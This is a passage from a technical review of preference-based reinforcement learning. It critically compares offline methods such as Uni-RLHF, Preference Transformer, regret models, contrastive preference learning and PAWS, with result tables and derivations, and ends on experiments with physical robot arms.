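|---|---|---|---|
| 9 locomotion and 6 AntMaze | 30,000 | 200 | 12.0 million |
| 6 Adroit hand and 3 driving | 18,000 | 50 | 1.8 million |
| 5 Atari | 10,000 | 40 | 0.8 million |
| Walker with attributes | 4,000 | 200 | 1.6 million |
| Total | 62,000 | | 16.2 million |

Watching every pair once, side by side, takes 60 hours at the frame rates listed in the paper, or 36 minutes per worker. Still, 2,000 comparisons is a lot for one task. The clips for a single locomotion task contain 800,000 steps, nearly as many as a typical D4RL recording, although some steps will appear in several clips. By contrast, the rater in the 2017 backflip experiment saw about 1% of the robot's experience.

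The locomotion rules include criteria that are missing from the hidden reward. For Walker, workers must prefer a robot that walks normally to one that walks on one leg or is about to fall, even if the normal walker covers less ground. Such a rule would have penalised the one-legged gait that earned the maximum score on the Control Suite. But the experiments score the finished policies with the benchmark's own reward, so a policy can lose points for behaviour that workers were told to prefer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that scoring with a predefined reward is a limitation, since a real application may not have one. Workers must also favour low energy use, which is hard to judge from a video.

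### Training policies from the labels

The offline procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the labels.
2. Use it to assign a reward to every step in the recording.
3. Run an ordinary offline algorithm on the recording with these rewards.

The reward model was either a simple network that scored each step separately or a transformer that also used the preceding steps and learned which moments to weight most. The simple version averaged the outputs of three networks, each with three layers of 256 units, and kept rewards between −1 and 1.

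The three offline algorithms handle distribution shift differently. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates returns using only actions that occur in the recording. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers its estimates for actions missing from the recording. TD3BC takes an ordinary off-policy algorithm and adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

The table shows the average scores, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. Each result averages three runs.

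| Algorithm and tasks | True reward | Scripted labels, simple network | Scripted labels, transformer | Crowd labels, simple network | Crowd labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, locomotion | 81.6 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| CQL, locomotion | 78.3 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC, locomotion | 76.5 | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| IQL, AntMaze | 57.2 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
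| CQL, AntMaze | 50.7 | 29.3 | 45.6 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
| TD3BC, AntMaze | 19.3 | 28.4 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| IQL, Adroit hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| CQL, Adroit hand | 2.1 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| TD3BC, Adroit hand | 14.2 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that human labels are competitive with hand-designed rewards, which is a fair conclusion for IQL. Compared with those rewards, crowd labels lowered IQL's scores by about 8 points on the locomotion tasks with the simple network, almost exactly as much as scripted labels did, and hardly at all in AntMaze. With CQL, every kind of label lowered locomotion scores by more than 20 points. Scripted labels did no better than crowd labels there, so the workers' mistakes can't be the main cause of the drop.

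The paper's second claim, that the transformer is more stable and better on average, holds for crowd labels with CQL and TD3BC. With IQL, it fails on locomotion because of a single recording, Hopper's medium-replay set, where the simple network scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7. Without that recording, the transformer would lead by 74.9 to 71.6. CQL with the transformer also collapsed on Walker's medium-replay set, scoring 1.8. With only three runs per result, one or two failures can change a ranking. TD3BC averaged 74.5 on one Walker recording, with a standard deviation of 59.

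Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer suits human labels because people judge a clip by its key events. The TD3BC results on locomotion fit this explanation, since the transformer raised the score by 20 points with crowd labels and lowered it by 11 with scripted ones. With IQL, it lowered the score by about 4 points with both kinds of label, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

Uni-RLHF also argues that scripted labels can be short-sighted, while people take a global view of the clip. But the scripted teacher also judges the whole clip, and crowd labels do better than scripted ones in some columns of the results table and worse in others.

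Some of the reference scores are unreliable. TD3BC's three Walker results with the true reward match IQL's to the last digit, including the standard deviations, which is very unlikely for two different algorithms. The gap between TD3BC's scores with the true reward and with crowd labels is therefore uncertain.

The Adroit averages are also misleading. CQL's average is twenty times higher with learned rewards than with the true one, almost entirely because of three recordings of an expert, on which it scored about zero with the true reward and more than 100 with every learned reward. IQL scored between 107 and 129 on the same recordings with the true reward, so the fault lies in the CQL runs. The list of labelled datasets also omits these three recordings, and the paper doesn't explain which labels the crowd results on them used. On the remaining six, hammering and door-opening scores stayed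 in single digits for nearly every method, including IQL with the true reward, so only the pen task is informative. On that task, IQL scored about 81 with the true reward and between 60 and 64 with crowd labels.

The driving tasks are scored by how often the car reaches its goal, which avoids the problem of scoring with the hidden reward. Their hand-written reward had eight terms and took several rounds of adjustment. IQL succeeded in 70% of attempts with that reward, 71% with crowd labels and 63% with scripted labels. Crowd labels did slightly better than the hand-written reward overall because success on the left turn rose from 53% to 70%, though it fell on the other two tasks.

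### A walker with adjustable attributes

The attribute experiment used the Control Suite's Walker. Workers compared clips on speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and "humanness" (how closely the movement resembled a person's). A version of TD3BC then learned a single policy that takes the desired strength of each attribute as input.

Yuan and colleagues ran this policy for 1,000 steps and changed the target every 200. The Walker's measured speed and torso height followed the changes. For humanness, which no sensor measures, they recorded three walks with targets of 0.1, 0.6 and 1, and asked five people to pick the most and least human-like without knowing the targets. All five correctly picked the most human-like walk, and four correctly picked the least. If they had been guessing, all five would have picked the most human-like walk about once in 243 tries. But everyone watched the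 same three videos, so the test shows that people agreed about these walks and gives little evidence of how reliably the policy follows the target.

This is a good use of human labels because one recording yields many behaviours. Without the labels, the program could not identify which walks look human.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

The locomotion results are evidence of a good learned reward only if a policy needs one to score well, and on many offline recordings it doesn't. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) reported that replacing every reward in a recording with zero, or with a constant, often produced policies as good as those trained on the true reward. A policy could therefore score well even if its reward model had learned nothing from the raters.

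*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) extended that work. On Hopper's medium recording, the algorithm advantage-weighted regression (AWR) scored 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 with a constant equal to the average reward, and 964 with a reward of zero. On HalfCheetah's medium recording, the scores were 4,096, 3,984 and 3,898, in the same order.

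AWR may exaggerate the problem, because it becomes imitation when all rewards are zero and it used the true reward poorly on several recordings. It scored only 468 when trained on HalfCheetah's expert data, about a ninth of its score with the medium data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested five other algorithms, including IQL and CQL, in about 16,000 training runs. They replaced the true reward with zero, with random numbers, or with its negative, which rewards a robot for doing the task badly. On some recordings, policies trained this way still hopped forward without falling, and occasionally beat policies trained on the true reward.

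#### Why a wrong reward can work

Li and colleagues trace the effect to the caution built into offline algorithms. To avoid errors about actions it has no evidence for, an offline algorithm treats anything outside the recording as bad. They prove that a sufficiently cautious algorithm approximately solves the problem

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c(\pi)\le 0.$$

Here $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under the supplied reward $\tilde r$, whether or not that reward is correct. The cost $c$ is 1 for any state-action pair missing from the recording and 0 otherwise, so the condition requires the policy never to leave the recorded behaviour. They call the tendency to stay within it a survival instinct. If every policy that stays within the recorded behaviour also does the task well, the supplied reward hardly matters.

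Their example is a grid with a key and some lava. The recording stops whenever the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. So the only way to stay within the recorded behaviour for long is to go to the key. A cautious algorithm does so with any of the three wrong rewards, while an algorithm that imitates the recording step by step fails.

Hopper and Walker recordings have a similar bias because episodes end when the robot falls. In Hopper's medium recording, the return of an episode is almost proportional to its length, so avoiding a fall is most of the task. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks, but D4RL's data includes them.

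#### Which results survive the objection

The objection is weaker for some recordings than for others. Li and colleagues found that a wrong reward generally led to worse policies on the medium-replay recordings of Hopper and Walker, which contain many different ways of staying upright. The same was true of HalfCheetah's medium-expert recording, where all episodes last 1,000 steps and performance ranges from very poor to nearly expert. Wrong rewards also harm IQL less than CQL, which failed with them on almost all the Walker recordings. IQL's good scores from crowd labels are therefore weaker evidence of the labels' quality than the same scores from CQL would have been.

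Averaging the Uni-RLHF scores over just these three recordings gives a harder test:

| Algorithm | True reward | Scripted labels, simple network | Crowd labels, simple network | Crowd labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 91.4 | 77.0 | 81.8 | 57.1 |
| CQL | 87.9 | 23.6 | 28.4 | 39.9 |
| TD3BC | 79.1 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 61.4 |

The gap in scores between training on crowd labels and training on the true reward is wider here than over all nine locomotion recordings, for every algorithm and both reward models. With IQL and the simple network, it grows only from 8 to 10 points, which suggests that those labels were useful. With the transformer, it grows from 13 to 34. The Uni-RLHF paper doesn't report results for the same algorithms trained on a constant reward or on shuffled labels, which would have shown how much of each score the labels account for.

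Shin and colleagues had found no benefit from the true reward on Hopper's medium-replay recording, which contradicts the result of Li's team. AWR is again the likely reason. It did slightly worse on medium-replay than on the medium recording, whereas IQL scored 97 on medium-replay and 68 on medium, so the reward contained information that AWR did not use.

Neither team tested AntMaze or the Adroit hand, so it is unknown how much the labels contributed there. The labels' contribution is especially doubtful for the three Adroit recordings of an expert because, under the theory, almost any reward works when following the expert is the only way to stay within the data.

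The clearest exceptions to the objection are two mazes in which a ball has to reach a fixed goal. In the recordings, the ball travels between random locations, so imitation doesn't lead to the goal. In the small maze, AWR scored 104 with the true reward and about 56 with a constant or zero reward. In the medium maze, it scored 135 with the true reward and at most 35 with the others. Shin and colleagues also kept a traffic-merging task and HalfCheetah's random recording, which only just met their criterion. They kept one kitchen recording too, but its scores with the true reward and with zero reward, both 0.3, are rounded too coarsely to show a difference.

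These mazes provide some of the best evidence that people's answers matter in offline training. Six participants compared clips from the medium maze to teach the ball where to go, and the best version of the method scored 122.6, far above any score achieved with a constant reward. All six also taught the ball to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although no recorded clip contained a full circuit.

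Learning a task that is absent from the recording is an even stronger test, because staying close to the data can't produce it. Shin and colleagues recorded a cart and pole moving at random, then used preferences to train three behaviours. After training, the pole stayed balanced and in view for 111 steps of a 200-step episode, compared with 23 in the recording. It spun anticlockwise in view for 190 steps, compared with 72, and clockwise for 128, compared with 71.

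### Later use of the labels

Later research has reused the crowd labels. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a different kind of reward model on both the crowd and the scripted labels. The model is based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The paper then trains policies with the same three offline algorithms on the locomotion and Adroit tasks.

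Other researchers prefer fewer labels from better-informed raters. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses labels that two other teams collected from domain experts. Instead of 2,000 pairs per recording, these sets have 500 for each Hopper and Walker replay recording and 100 for each of the others. Most of the labels still describe D4RL locomotion and Adroit recordings, so a high score needs the same check against a constant reward.

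## How people judge a clip, and training without a separate reward model

The standard method assumes that a rater judges a clip by adding up a reward for every step, that all steps count equally, and that each reward depends only on the robot's state and action at that moment. People may not judge clips this way, so some researchers let the reward depend on earlier steps and give decisive moments more weight. Others assume that people judge how good each action was, which lets them train a policy without a separate reward model.

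### Earlier steps and decisive moments

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) points out that a rater watches a clip from start to finish, so an early event can change how a later one looks. People also react strongly to remarkable moments. The paper cites an eye-tracking study in which video-game players took longer to react and moved their eyes more when a large reward or penalty was possible.

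Their reward model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the plain sum of rewards with a weighted one:

$$W_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_{i,t}\,\hat r_{i,t}.$$

The reward $\hat r_{i,t}$ depends on everything in clip $i$ up to step $t$, and the weight $w_{i,t}$ depends on the whole clip, including what happens after step $t$.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes both quantities. Its first part reads the states and actions in order and produces a vector $x_t$ that summarises the clip up to step $t$. A "preference attention layer" then turns each $x_t$ into a reward $\hat r_t$ and two further vectors, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$. The product $q_i\cdot k_t$ measures how relevant step $t$ is to step $i$. The layer converts these products into shares that add up to 1 for each $i$, then averages the shares over all $i$:

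$$w_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{q_i\cdot k_{t'}}}.$$

The weights in a clip therefore also add up to 1, and a step gets a large weight if it is relevant to many other steps.

Suppose one backflip clip has a clumsy run-up and a good landing, with rewards of −1, −1 and 3, and another has a smooth run-up and a fall, with rewards of 1, 1 and −1. Both add up to 1, so the standard formula predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either clip. If the steps are weighted 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the totals become 2.2 and −0.6, and the predicted probability that the rater prefers the clip with the good landing rises to 94%. A standard reward model could also learn to favour the landing by giving landings larger rewards, but it can't change the importance of a step according to the rest of the clip.

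But Kim and colleagues train the policy on $\hat r_t$ alone, without the weights, so in this example it would receive the same total reward from both clips even though the model predicts a clear preference. They suggest using the weights in reinforcement learning as future work.

### Preference Transformer with human and scripted labels

Kim and colleagues labelled the pairs of three-second clips themselves, between 100 and 1,000 pairs per recording. They say labelling took at most 10 minutes for most recordings, which can't be right for those with 500 pairs, because it leaves at most 1.2 seconds per pair. They then used the offline algorithm IQL to train policies on the Hopper and Walker recordings, four AntMaze recordings, and robosuite tasks in which an arm lifts a cube or moves a can. The table shows normalised scores for locomotion and AntMaze and success rates for manipulation, all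 averaged over eight runs.

| Tasks | Task reward | Standard model, human labels | Preference Transformer, human labels | Standard model, scripted labels | Preference Transformer, scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| AntMaze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 | 26.3 | 50.0 |
| Manipulation | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 77.6 |

With human labels, Preference Transformer nearly matched the task reward on locomotion, and in AntMaze it came much closer to the task reward than the standard model did. A third model, a recurrent network that retained information from earlier steps but weighted them all equally, scored 71.0, 24.3 and 68.7, so memory alone did not produce the gains.

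In the locomotion result, the transformer's lead nearly disappears when the labels come from a program that adds up rewards, which suggests that people don't add them up. But most of the lead comes from one recording, Hopper's medium-replay set, on which the standard model scored 11.6 and the transformer 84.5. On the other three recordings, the standard model averaged 79.4 and the transformer 83.5. When Yuan and colleagues used a transformer reward model in Uni-RLHF, it failed on the Hopper medium-replay set, while the simple network did well.

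In AntMaze, the transformer's lead was almost as large with scripted labels as with human ones, so the lead can't come mainly from how people judge. Kim and colleagues suggest that the clip's history helps the transformer learn a better-shaped reward. The number of labels may matter too, since the two kinds of reward model scored almost the same in AntMaze when used with IQL and trained on 2,000 crowd labels per recording from Uni-RLHF.

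Kim and colleagues also found that, in AntMaze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over, while the reward increased as the robot approached the goal. A scripted teacher preferred a clip in which the Ant was nearer the goal but had landed on its back, whereas the human rater preferred the clip in which it was upright. Human and scripted labels often disagreed on all the tasks.

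Remembering earlier steps helps most clearly on a task that requires counting. Kim and colleagues used a reward model with this memory to teach Hopper a double backflip from 300 comparisons, in three batches of 100, with PEBBLE's training procedure. Training with the standard reward model failed. They explain that the reward must depend on how many rotations the robot has already made, which a reward based only on the current state and action may not capture.

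### Judging actions by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far each action falls short of the best available one. They call the total shortfall over a clip its regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that any policy can expect from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest return after taking action $a$ there. Then

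$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The optimal advantage of an action, $Q^*-V^*$, is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The probability that a rater prefers a clip follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with negative regret in place of summed rewards.

In one example, a robot on a grid loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and the other two steps away from it. Both clips earn −2, so the standard model predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. The steps towards the goal have no regret, but the steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot has used two moves and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore gives a 98% probability that the rater prefers the first clip.

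If nothing in the task is random, the regret of a clip simplifies to

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

so the model takes account of where the robot starts and ends up, as well as what it earns on the way. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, since only the scrape carries a penalty, yet most people would presumably prefer the second.

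The regret model rates a good decision highly even if chance makes it turn out badly. Buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not it wins, whereas the standard model predicts a preference for the winning ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the questions they see.

#### What regret-based answers reveal

If people judge clips by regret, their answers can be used to identify a constant shift in the reward, which can't be determined under the standard model. In the grid example, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step makes it best to avoid the goal forever, but two equally long clips still have equal sums. The two rewards can be told apart under the regret model because steps towards the goal have positive regret only when the reward is +1.

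Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons covering every possible pair of clips of a fixed length identify a reward with the same best policies as the original if raters judge by regret, but not always if they judge by summed reward. In one counterexample, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. A rater who always prefers the higher sum ranks winning first, the safe action second and losing last whether the prize is 9 or 11, even though the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10.

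#### The study with delivery vans

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers watched a van drive through a grid of streets towards a destination worth 50 points. The van lost 50 points for hitting a sheep, 1 for an ordinary road square and 2 for a brick one. Coins added a point and roadblocks subtracted one. The workers first learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues removed workers who seemed to misunderstand the task, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

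The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 on held-back answers, compared with 0.62 for the standard model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer the worker gave, so both models left most of the variation unexplained. A separate test supports the regret model more directly, because among pairs with the same difference in summed rewards, workers tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more.

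The regret model's learned rewards also led to better policies. With about 18 to 90 answers, they produced a nearly optimal policy more often than the standard model's did. With 180 or more, both models always produced one, although the regret model's policies usually earned slightly more reward. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data to help the standard model. Without that data, the standard model's policies did worse than random driving.

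This is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards within a clip. But the workers knew the reward exactly and had practised the task, and the grid was small enough to calculate the best return from every square. A person comparing two unfamiliar gaits may not know what the best action would have been. For a robot with continuous movements, computing $V^*$ also takes a lot of computation, and $V^*$ changes whenever the learned reward changes. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features.

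*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) says the standard model remains appealing because learning a reward with it is simpler and a large body of research already builds on it.

Using the wrong model of how people judge clips may also do less harm than expected. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the training method is based on total reward. The network trained as a reward model then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) prove that an exact optimal advantage, used as a reward, has the same best policy as the original reward. It is also easier to learn from than the original reward, because looking one step ahead is enough to find the best action. This supports the suspicion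 of one reviewer of the 2017 experiments that people were judging something closer to value than to reward.

### Contrastive preference learning

If people's answers already contain information about the best actions, fitting a reward and then searching for those actions may be an unnecessary detour. Hejna and colleagues train the policy on the comparisons directly. Their derivation has three steps:

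1. Start from the regret model, in which the probability of a preference depends on the difference between the clips' summed optimal advantages.
2. Assume that the ideal policy maximises return plus a bonus for random actions, as in soft actor-critic. For this objective, $A^*(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $A^*$ is the optimal advantage, $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.
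3. Substitute this expression into the regret model, and replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi$ that is in training.

The loss for a preferred clip (+) and a rejected one (−) is then

$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{S^+}}{e^{S^+}+e^{S^-}},\qquad S^{\pm}=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\ln\pi(a^{\pm}_t\mid s^{\pm}_t).$$

Training raises the probability of the actions in the preferred clip relative to those in the rejected one. For example, suppose the log-probabilities add up to −60 over the preferred clip and −70 over the rejected one, with $\alpha=0.1$ and no discounting. Then $S^+=-6$ and $S^-=-7$, and the predicted probability of the rater's answer is 0.731, as in the earlier reward-model example with sums of 2 and 1. The algorithm needs no reward model, critic or new experience. The constant shift also disappears, because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1. Direct preference optimisation,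 a method for text, is the special case in which both clips last one step and start from the same state.

When the number of comparisons is limited, many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions missing from the recording. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply $S^-$ by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the example, suppose the log-probabilities add up to −60 for each clip. Raising both totals to −40 leaves the original loss at 0.69, but with $\lambda=0.5$ it lowers the loss from 3.05 to 2.13. This pushes the policy towards the recorded actions, even those in rejected clips.

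#### Results on arm tasks and human labels

Hejna and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning on six Meta-World tasks, using 64-step clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. An expert policy labeled the clips by estimating regret, so the labels matched the method's assumption that preferences depend on regret. With 10,000 comparisons and numerical observations, the method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it did about as well as learning a reward and then running IQL, and it needed only 2.1 million network weights instead of 9.6 million and 10.2 hours of training instead of 16.5.

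Its lead was larger when the program labelled every possible pair. For 2,500 clips, that means about 3.1 million comparisons. A program can easily supply that many, but people would have to rank the clips instead of comparing every pair.

Hejna and colleagues also tested the method on the labels that Kim and colleagues had collected. These contain only 100 or 500 comparisons per recording, so Hejna's group first trained a network to predict which of two whole clips the rater would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. Training therefore needs a second network again, although this one doesn't score individual steps.

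| Recording | Standard reward with IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The replay recordings are more informative because wrong rewards generally lead to worse policies on them. Contrastive preference learning trailed Preference Transformer on both. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker replay labels may not follow the regret model, because a single rater applied rules planned in advance. That is plausible, but such rules are common in the field, including in the 2017 experiments and Uni-RLHF.

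The table also weakens the case for Preference Transformer. On Hopper's replay recording, the standard reward scored 60.2 in this table but 11.6 in the tests by Kim and colleagues, which used the same human labels and the same offline algorithm. Implementation can therefore change the score as much as the choice of theory about human judgement does.

The method requires the rater's discount factor, which is hard to determine. Long clips take a lot of memory because the loss covers every step of both clips at once. Hejna and colleagues tested the method only on fixed recordings.

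### Inverse preference learning

Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh had removed the reward network in a different way in *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023). Their method keeps the critic and calculates the reward from it. For a fixed policy, the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging gives

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

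where $s'$ is the next state and $V$ is its value under the same critic and policy. If the critic gives an action a return of 10 and the next state a value of 9.5, with a discount factor of 0.99, the implied reward is $10-9.405=0.595$. Training adjusts the critic until these implied rewards agree with the rater's comparisons, while also pushing it towards the returns of the best policy.

Contrastive preference learning trains only a policy, whereas reinforcement learning is still needed to train the critic in inverse preference learning. Hejna and Sadigh report that inverse preference learning gets results competitive with methods that have two to ten times as many network weights. They name instability as a core limitation, because the implied reward and the policy both keep changing during training.

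### PAWS and the weight of a whole clip

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem that remains even if the theory of human judgement is right. Most methods train the policy on the scores of individual steps, but a rater's answer constrains only the total score of a clip.

PAWS does use a separate network, which estimates advantages and learns from comparisons under the regret model. But the policy update uses only the clip's total advantage $A(\tau)$. The policy learns to imitate the recorded clips, giving more weight to those with higher totals:

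$$\max_\theta\;\sum_{\tau}e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}\sum_{t}\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\lambda$ controls how selective the imitation is, and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in contrastive preference learning. If two clips have total advantages of 2 and 0, the better one counts 7.4 times as much at $\lambda=1$ and only 1.6 times as much at $\lambda=4$. Taranovic and colleagues choose $\lambda$ to give a target effective number of clips, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of clip $i$. This number equals the actual number of clips if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single clip dominates. They set it to 10% of the data on Meta-World and 30% on locomotion.

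The table shows average success rates, in percent, for PAWS and the other methods on ten Meta-World tasks, with ten runs each and labels from an expert policy.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| Simple network with IQL | 48.9 | 70.7 |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Inverse preference learning | 45.7 | 59.8 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
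| PAWS, simple network | 50.8 | 78.3 |
| PAWS, transformer | 51.6 | 78.2 |

PAWS had a clear lead with 500 comparisons but hardly any with 50, when it did worse than plain imitation on three of the ten tasks. The two methods without a reward network both did worse than plain imitation with 50 comparisons. However, the rival methods ran with settings recommended for earlier experiments, which may not have suited the new data. The scores show that at least one version of PAWS beat every rival on each of the four locomotion tasks at each budget, but they do not support Taranovic and colleagues' statement that both versions did.

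A test within PAWS better isolates the effect of basing each action's weight on the clip's total estimated advantage. With 500 comparisons, using each action's own estimated advantage instead reduced success from 78% to 67% with the simple network and from 78% to 63% with the transformer. Shortening the clips used in the policy update from 64 steps to 8, without retraining the advantage network, reduced success from 78.2% to 64.3%.

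These results depend on the recordings, which contain equal amounts of behaviour from four policies ranging from poor to expert. A clip from a poor policy is likely to be poor throughout, so one weight for the whole clip makes sense. Taranovic and colleagues expect weights for single actions to work better if quality varies randomly from step to step. PAWS gives the whole clip one weight, so a backflip clip that the rater chose for its landing would also teach the policy the clumsy run-up.

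Ten people outside the research team also labeled clips, each comparing 50 pairs for pressing a button and 50 for opening a door. Each training run used one person's answers. On the door task, PAWS with the simple network succeeded in 86.0% of attempts, compared with 76.9% for Preference Transformer, 73.6% for plain imitation and 55.6% for contrastive preference learning. On the button task, it succeeded in 56.2%, barely above Preference Transformer's 55.2%. After the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, PAWS's lead on the door task remained statistically significant over every other method except Preference Transformer.

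## Human feedback on physical robots

Every preference-trained policy described so far acted in a simulator, even when people provided its labels. A physical robot gathers experience only in real time. The standard algorithm needed 20 million steps to learn most Meta-World tasks from a written reward. At ten actions a second, one robot arm would need 23 days of continuous movement to take that many steps, and longer in practice because of hardware wear and the need for someone to put the objects back after each attempt. A policy that is still exploring can also do damage. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) name unstable contacts, stress on the hardware and irreversible failures as the main risks in *OHP-RL*.

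Labels also take longer to collect on physical robots. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) took about a day to gather 200 rankings for a single task in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, whereas the 2017 raters could have compared 200 pairs of simulated clips in 10 to 17 minutes. Much of the difference probably comes from waiting for the robot to perform the behaviour.

Experiments on physical robots also have no hidden reward for scoring the finished policy, so a person, or a classifier trained on images of success, has to judge every test run. Most results below are therefore based on 5 to 50 attempts per method.

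### Comparisons borrowed from earlier tasks

One way to ask for fewer labels is to start with a reward model that has already seen similar tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, pretrain the model on comparisons from old tasks, so that a few comparisons are enough to adapt it to a new one. They look for starting weights $\psi$ that minimise

$$\sum_i L\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big),$$

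where $D_i$ holds the comparisons for old task $i$, $L$ is the usual preference loss and $\alpha$ is a step size. The expression inside the brackets is the model after one small update on that task. Pretraining therefore favours weights that become accurate quickly, even if they are not accurate for any task beforehand. When new answers arrive, the program returns to the pretrained weights and adapts them to all the answers so far.

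With a perfect scripted teacher, this method solved almost all of six new Meta-World tasks with success rates near 100%. It used 1,000 comparisons for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 25,000 and 50,000 for PEBBLE. The saving applies only to the new task. Pretraining used 1.5 million comparisons, with 6,000 for each of 25 variations of ten old tasks, all generated from written rewards.

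Hejna and Sadigh also collected feedback from real people, but only on simulated tasks. An experienced user gave 36 answers for moving a point to a goal, 48 for reaching with a two-jointed arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. The session for the door took about an hour, including the training between batches. Pairs on which the reward models disagreed often looked identical to the user, so Hejna and Sadigh let the user skip pairs and drew half of the pairs for the window and door at random. With the same number of answers, PEBBLE could not close the window at all. Four people then tried the reaching task, and each got a better policy from Hejna and Sadigh's pretrained model than from PEBBLE. Performance fell when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

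Hejna and Sadigh ran the hardware test on a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research laboratories. They first trained the policies in a simulator, using comparisons from a program instead of human labels (200 for reaching a point and 2,000 for pushing a block), and then ran them on the arm. The table shows the average distance from the goal at the end of an attempt.

| Task | Pretrained reward model | PEBBLE |
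|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Push block, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Push block, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

Pretraining helped in all four cases, but none of the averages met Hejna and Sadigh's threshold for success, which was within 2.5 cm for a reach and 5 cm for a push. The experiment is evidence that policies trained on such rewards can move from a simulator to a real arm, but it doesn't show whether a person could teach the arm this way.

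### Twenty rankings for picking up a fork

Tian and colleagues used human labels on a physical robot. Their Franka arm had learned from 100 demonstrations per task to pick up a cup, a bag of chips and a fork, but it often did so in ways the user disliked. It touched the inside of the cup instead of taking the handle, squeezed the middle of the bag instead of holding the edge, and grasped the fork by its tines instead of its handle. The user also wanted it to place the fork gently in a bowl instead of dropping it.

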